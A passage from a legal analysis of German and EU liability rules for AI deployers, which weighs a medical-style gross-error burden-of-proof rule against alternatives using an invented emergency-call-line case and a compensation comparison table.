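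German business associations opposed parts of the reform. The *Stellungnahme Regierungsentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) from the DIHK, the national association of chambers of commerce, objects that §§ 19 and 20 contradict fundamental principles of German civil procedure and that companies would have to prepare elaborate documentation to protect themselves against claimants fishing for evidence. The DIHK also called the burden-of-proof rules incomplete and a disadvantage for Germany as a business location. In an entry in the parliamentary Lobbyregister (2026), the industry federation BDI complained that the reform tilts a balanced liability system against industry and called for courts to interpret it narrowly.

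The presumptions can shift the burden of proof to manufacturers, but only under the conditions in Article 10. The German parliament had little freedom to soften requirements set by the EU.

### Why deployers are mostly unaffected

According to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026), the new Act covers manufacturers and, under certain conditions, importers, suppliers, fulfilment companies and online platforms. A business that merely uses an AI system belongs to none of these groups. Januschewsky gives the example of a tax adviser who drafts letters to clients with ChatGPT. The adviser remains liable for mistakes in the letters under the ordinary rules, but does not become a manufacturer.

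A deployer can become a manufacturer by substantially modifying a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then putting it on the market or into service. Januschewsky thinks this would include someone who adapts an open-source program and supplies it to customers as their own product.

The withdrawal of the AILD therefore matters most when a deployer misused a system that had no defect, or when product liability does not cover the loss, as with discrimination by a hiring system. If the cleaning robot had no defect, the visitor with the broken hip has no claim against its manufacturer. She has to sue the operator for negligence and convince a German court that the robot would have stopped if the operator had cleaned its sensors.

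## Could a gross-error rule be applied to those who deploy AI?

The gross-error rule already covers some deployers of AI, because doctors and hospitals are liable for their own errors when they use AI. In *Fault-Based Liability for Medical Malpractice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a comparison of German and Greek law, Maroudas (2024) thinks § 630h(5) can apply when a doctor fails to install a very important update and the software then contributes to a wrong diagnosis. The omission would still have to be gross.

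### What doctors owe when they use AI

According to Katzenmeier, in *Haftungsrechtliche Rahmenbedingungen der Digitalisierung des Gesundheitswesens*, German courts require doctors and hospitals that treat patients with technical equipment to learn how to use it, follow the operating instructions exactly, keep checking that it works and have specialists maintain it. The unpredictability of AI makes these duties stricter. But doctors do not guarantee that their equipment will work, and using an AI system that meets the requirements is not in itself a breach of duty.

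Herbert Zech disagrees on the last point. In a 2020 expert opinion for the German lawyers' congress, he treated a system's autonomy as a reason to hold its user liable. Katzenmeier replies that German law requires fault, and that a doctor who could not have recognised the system's error was not careless. He adds that a doctor may have to justify not using an available AI system if it is safer than a human.

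A wrong output is therefore not a treatment error, let alone a gross one, and the patient has to find a human mistake behind it. The presumption of error for fully controllable risks in § 630h(1) might help, but Katzenmeier and Gerald Spindler think it does not cover autonomous systems. A hospital can decide whether to use such a system, but it cannot fully control what the system does in a particular situation. Oliver Brand would apply the presumption anyway, because the system belongs to the hospital's own organisation.

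Maroudas shares Brand's concern for the patient, who has even less control than the hospital, but thinks the words "fully controllable" rule out Brand's reading. Even if Brand is right, the patient gains only a presumption that there was an error. Reversing the burden of proof on causation requires a gross error, and the fact that a risk materialised does not show how serious the underlying error was.

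Under Article 8 of Greece's 1994 consumer protection law, a patient must prove that the medical service caused the harm, but does not have to identify an error. The doctor must then prove either that there was no error or that the error did not cause the harm. Maroudas accepts that this rule is too harsh for ordinary medicine, where it comes close to liability without fault. But he defends it for AI, because the hospital chose the system, profits from it and can hire people to supervise it. He notes that Greek courts do not always apply the article as written.

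The German rule is much narrower, because it helps only patients who can already prove a gross error. When an AI system is opaque, proving any error may be the hardest part of the claim.

### What others have proposed for deployers

Maroudas applies the German rule only to medicine. Several proposals for deployers in general would also shift the burden of proof, but under different conditions.

The European Commission's Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies came closest to proposing a gross-error rule for AI. In *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019), it recommended reversing the burden of proof on causation when someone breaches a safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. In other cases the victim would normally still have to prove causation, but courts could ease that task after weighing factors such as how likely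 the technology was to have contributed and how well anyone could trace its workings afterwards. None of the group's 34 key findings makes the burden depend on how serious the breach was.

*Haftungsfragen der Künstlichen Intelligenz* (2023), by the Arbeitsgruppe „Digitaler Neustart“, a working group of the German states' justice ministers, describes another model that Zech considered. He thought courts could presume that damage resulted from a breach of duty by the manufacturer or operator, borrowing from the Civil Code's rules on employers, people who supervise children and owners of buildings. Zech did not think this would be enough, because connected systems can fail for so many reasons that it can be hard to identify who is responsible, so he preferred strict liability for manufacturers and professional operators of learning or connected systems that directly control hardware.

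The lawyers' congress voted in 2022 to make operators liable for presumed fault unless they rebut the presumption, following the rules for employers and building owners. It wanted strict liability only for systems about as dangerous as cars or aircraft. Katzenmeier would go further than presumed fault by treating an AI system like an employee for whose wrongful acts the employer is liable, and by abolishing the employer's defence of careful selection and supervision. He cites Luisa Mühlböck and Jochen Taupitz, who wrote about medical AI in 2021, among the scholars who see a gap in liability.

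The Arbeitsgruppe „Digitaler Neustart“ rejected general strict liability. It argued that opacity and connectivity make it harder to establish what caused an injury, but do not in themselves make AI more dangerous. It therefore concluded that the law of evidence should provide the remedy, by making proof easier or, if necessary, reversing the burden. This argument supports some rule of this kind, but does not explain why the rule should depend on a gross error.

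### A call that the system closes

An invented case shows what a gross-error rule would add. A company runs an emergency call line answered by an AI system. The manufacturer has instructed the company to pass unclear calls to a human dispatcher, but the company ignores this to save on staff. A woman having a stroke calls. The system does not understand her slurred speech and ends the call. A neighbour finds her hours later, and she remains paralysed on one side.

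If the operator had followed the instruction, there would have been an 80% chance that the system passed the call on and the dispatcher sent help. Prompt help would have had a 35% chance of preventing the paralysis. The chance that the operator's breach caused the paralysis is therefore 0.80 × 0.35, or 28%.

German courts might already be able to apply the reversal to those who deploy AI. In 2017 the BGH applied it to a home emergency call service whose human staff had left a customer without a doctor. The duty to protect callers is no weaker when software answers the phone. Extending the reversal to a bank that uses AI to assess borrowers would be a much larger step, because the bank's customers risk money rather than life or health.

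### The case for the rule

AI systems are opaque, like the living organisms that led the BGH to extend the rule to vets, but an expert may be able to rerun them under different conditions. Nobody can repeat a patient's stroke with an ambulance on its way, but an expert can replay the call with the handover switched on if the operator has kept a recording and the same version of the software. Replaying it many times may be how the expert arrives at the 80%.

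The operator is also more likely to have the evidence. Maroudas argues that hospitals, though they understand an AI system imperfectly, have far more information about it than the patient does. Similarly, the caller does not know which version of the software answered her or how the operator had configured it. Her lack of information supports a duty to disclose evidence at least as strongly as it supports reversing the burden of proof, although disclosure would not help her with the medical question.

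A gross-error rule would also be more moderate than the Greek rule or strict liability. It would shift the burden of proving causation to deployers who ignored an elementary precaution, but not to those who made an understandable mistake.

### The case against it

Calling a breach gross requires a standard that the deployer has clearly violated. Maroudas notes that medicine has not yet developed standards for using AI, so courts have to ask what a reasonably prudent doctor would have done. That test may identify a simple error, but it is a weak basis for finding a gross one. This objection is strong in disputes about which of two systems to buy or how closely to check the output, but weaker for the call line, because the duties to follow safety instructions and maintain equipment are older than AI, and an elementary rule need not be written down.

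A second difficulty is that deployers have few duties, as Wagner argued against the AILD. The Arbeitsgruppe „Digitaler Neustart“ expects that as systems become more independent, the operator's duties will shrink to selecting, starting and supervising them. A gross-error rule would not make operators liable for what they cannot control, because the claimant first has to prove that they breached a duty they could have fulfilled. But the rule would help fewer victims as deployers' duties shrink.

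The manufacturer may also be a better defendant, since it designs the system and can often change it through updates long after the sale. Katzenmeier counters that the user benefits from the system and decides when, where and how to use it. A victim can also identify the user more easily than the maker of one faulty component in a network, and a user who has paid can try to recover the money from the manufacturer. On the call line, the operator made the decisive mistake, so suing the manufacturer would make little sense unless the product was also defective.

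Fear of liability could make deployers too cautious. The operator might send so many calls to dispatchers that urgent callers have to wait, or give up a system that answers faster than people do. The gross-error rule limits this danger because operators can avoid the reversed burden of proof by taking elementary precautions. But they cannot always tell in advance which precautions a court will consider elementary, and a wrong guess could make them liable for the whole injury.

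In *Response of the European Law Institute to the Public Consultation*, Koch, Borghetti and colleagues object to any special rule for AI. They ask why people injured by a self-driving car should get compensation more easily than people injured by an ordinary one. If a human had hung up on the stroke victim, the medical uncertainty would have been the same. A rule for every emergency service, whether people or software answer the calls, would meet this objection. A rule only for AI would need a reason specific to AI, and here that reason applies only to the link between the operator's breach and the closed call.

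### Which duties could count as elementary?

Article 26 of the EU's AI Act sets out duties for deployers of high-risk systems, which include systems that evaluate and classify emergency calls. Four of them could matter for a gross-error rule:

- Deployers must use the system according to its instructions.
- They must give human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.
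- They must monitor the system, and suspend its use and inform the provider if they have reason to think it presents a risk.
- They must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

The duty to suspend a dangerous system is the best candidate for a gross-error rule. An operator who learns that the system is cutting off people in distress and leaves it running has made an error that simply must not happen. Whether a supervisor had enough training is more often a matter of degree. Article 26 also requires deployers to inform workers about certain systems, but this duty is not mainly meant to prevent injuries.

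Ignoring the provider's instructions should not automatically be a gross breach, because the provider could then shift liability to its customers by adding warnings to the manual. A court would have to ask whether the ignored instruction guarded against an obvious and serious danger. The instruction to hand over unclear calls easily passes that test, although an expert in emergency dispatch, rather than a doctor, would probably have to explain why.

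Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, these duties were to apply to systems such as the call line from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest. For accidents before the duties apply, claimants have to rely on the general duty of care. The result can be much the same, since the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies had already derived from it similar duties to choose the right system for the task, monitor it and maintain it.

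### Can a missing log replace a missing X-ray?

In the motorcyclist's case, the missing X-ray mattered because it would have shown a fracture that the doctors then had to treat. A log that the operator is supposed to review can serve the same function. Suppose a weekly check of closed calls would probably have revealed that the system was hanging up on people in distress, and that leaving it running after that would have been a gross breach. Under a rule modelled directly on the second sentence of § 630h(5), failing to check could then reverse the burden of proof even if it was only a simple error.

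Section 630h(3), which deals with gaps in medical records, is a better model if the operator reviewed the earlier logs but did not keep the log of this particular call. That log could not have prevented the injury and would only have helped to explain it. Under section 630h(3), if a doctor has not recorded an important measure, the court presumes that the doctor did not take it. A court applying this rule to the call line would presume that the operator had not switched on the handover, but not that this caused the paralysis.

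The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies wanted a broader rule, under which the court would presume whatever the missing log was needed to prove. This could cover the link between the operator's breach and the closed call, since an expert might have used the log to reconstruct what the system did. It could not cover the medical link, because no log shows how the woman would have responded to earlier treatment. If the manufacturer had provided no means of logging, the operator could recover from the manufacturer what it had paid because of the presumption. Koch and colleagues also regard logging duties for operators and a shift in the burden of proof as reasonable options.

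The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs limits how useful such a presumption would be. A victim who sues a year later may find that the operator has lawfully deleted the log, and it would be hard to justify holding the deletion against the operator.

### What the caller would receive

Suppose the paralysis causes damage of €100,000. Among a hundred such callers, the operator's breach causes 28 cases of paralysis, a loss of €2.8 million. The payments would be as follows:

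| Rule | One caller | A hundred callers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary proof | €0 | €0 |
| Gross-error rule | €100,000 | €10 million |
| AILD, Article 4 | €0 | €0 |
| Proportional liability | €28,000 | €2.8 million |
| Product claim, no defect | €0 | €0 |
| Product claim, defective system | €100,000 | €10 million |

Under ordinary proof, a 28% probability that the error caused the paralysis is far too low for the woman to succeed. Under a gross-error rule, the operator has to prove that she would have been paralysed anyway, and can show only a 72% probability of that. The exception for extremely unlikely causes does not apply at 28%.

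Article 4 of the AILD would have let the court presume that ignoring the instruction led the system to close the call. The exclusion for systems that only advise a human would not have applied, since the system closed the call itself. But the woman would still have had to prove that prompt help would have prevented the paralysis, and a 35% chance that it would have done so is not enough.

The Arbeitsgruppe „Digitaler Neustart“ thought a defendant should be able to defeat the Article 4 presumption by casting serious doubt on it, without having to prove the opposite. That would have made Article 4 weaker than a German burden reversal even for the causal link it covered. Liability modelled on the rule for employers has a similar gap, because the claimant must first prove that the AI system, in place of the employee, caused the injury. The 2019 expert group's proposal could close the gap by reversing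 the burden of proof on causation after the breach of a safety rule, even if the breach was not gross.

As in the knee example, only proportional liability matches the harm. The gross-error rule makes the operator pay more than three times as much.

A claim against the manufacturer depends on whether the system was defective. It might be defective if, for example, the operator could switch off the handover without any warning. The court would then probably presume the causal link under the PLD, as in the knee patient's case, and the manufacturer, like the operator, could not disprove it. But if the system was safe when used as instructed, the woman has a claim only against the operator. She then receives €100,000 if the court considers the operator's breach gross, and nothing if it does not.
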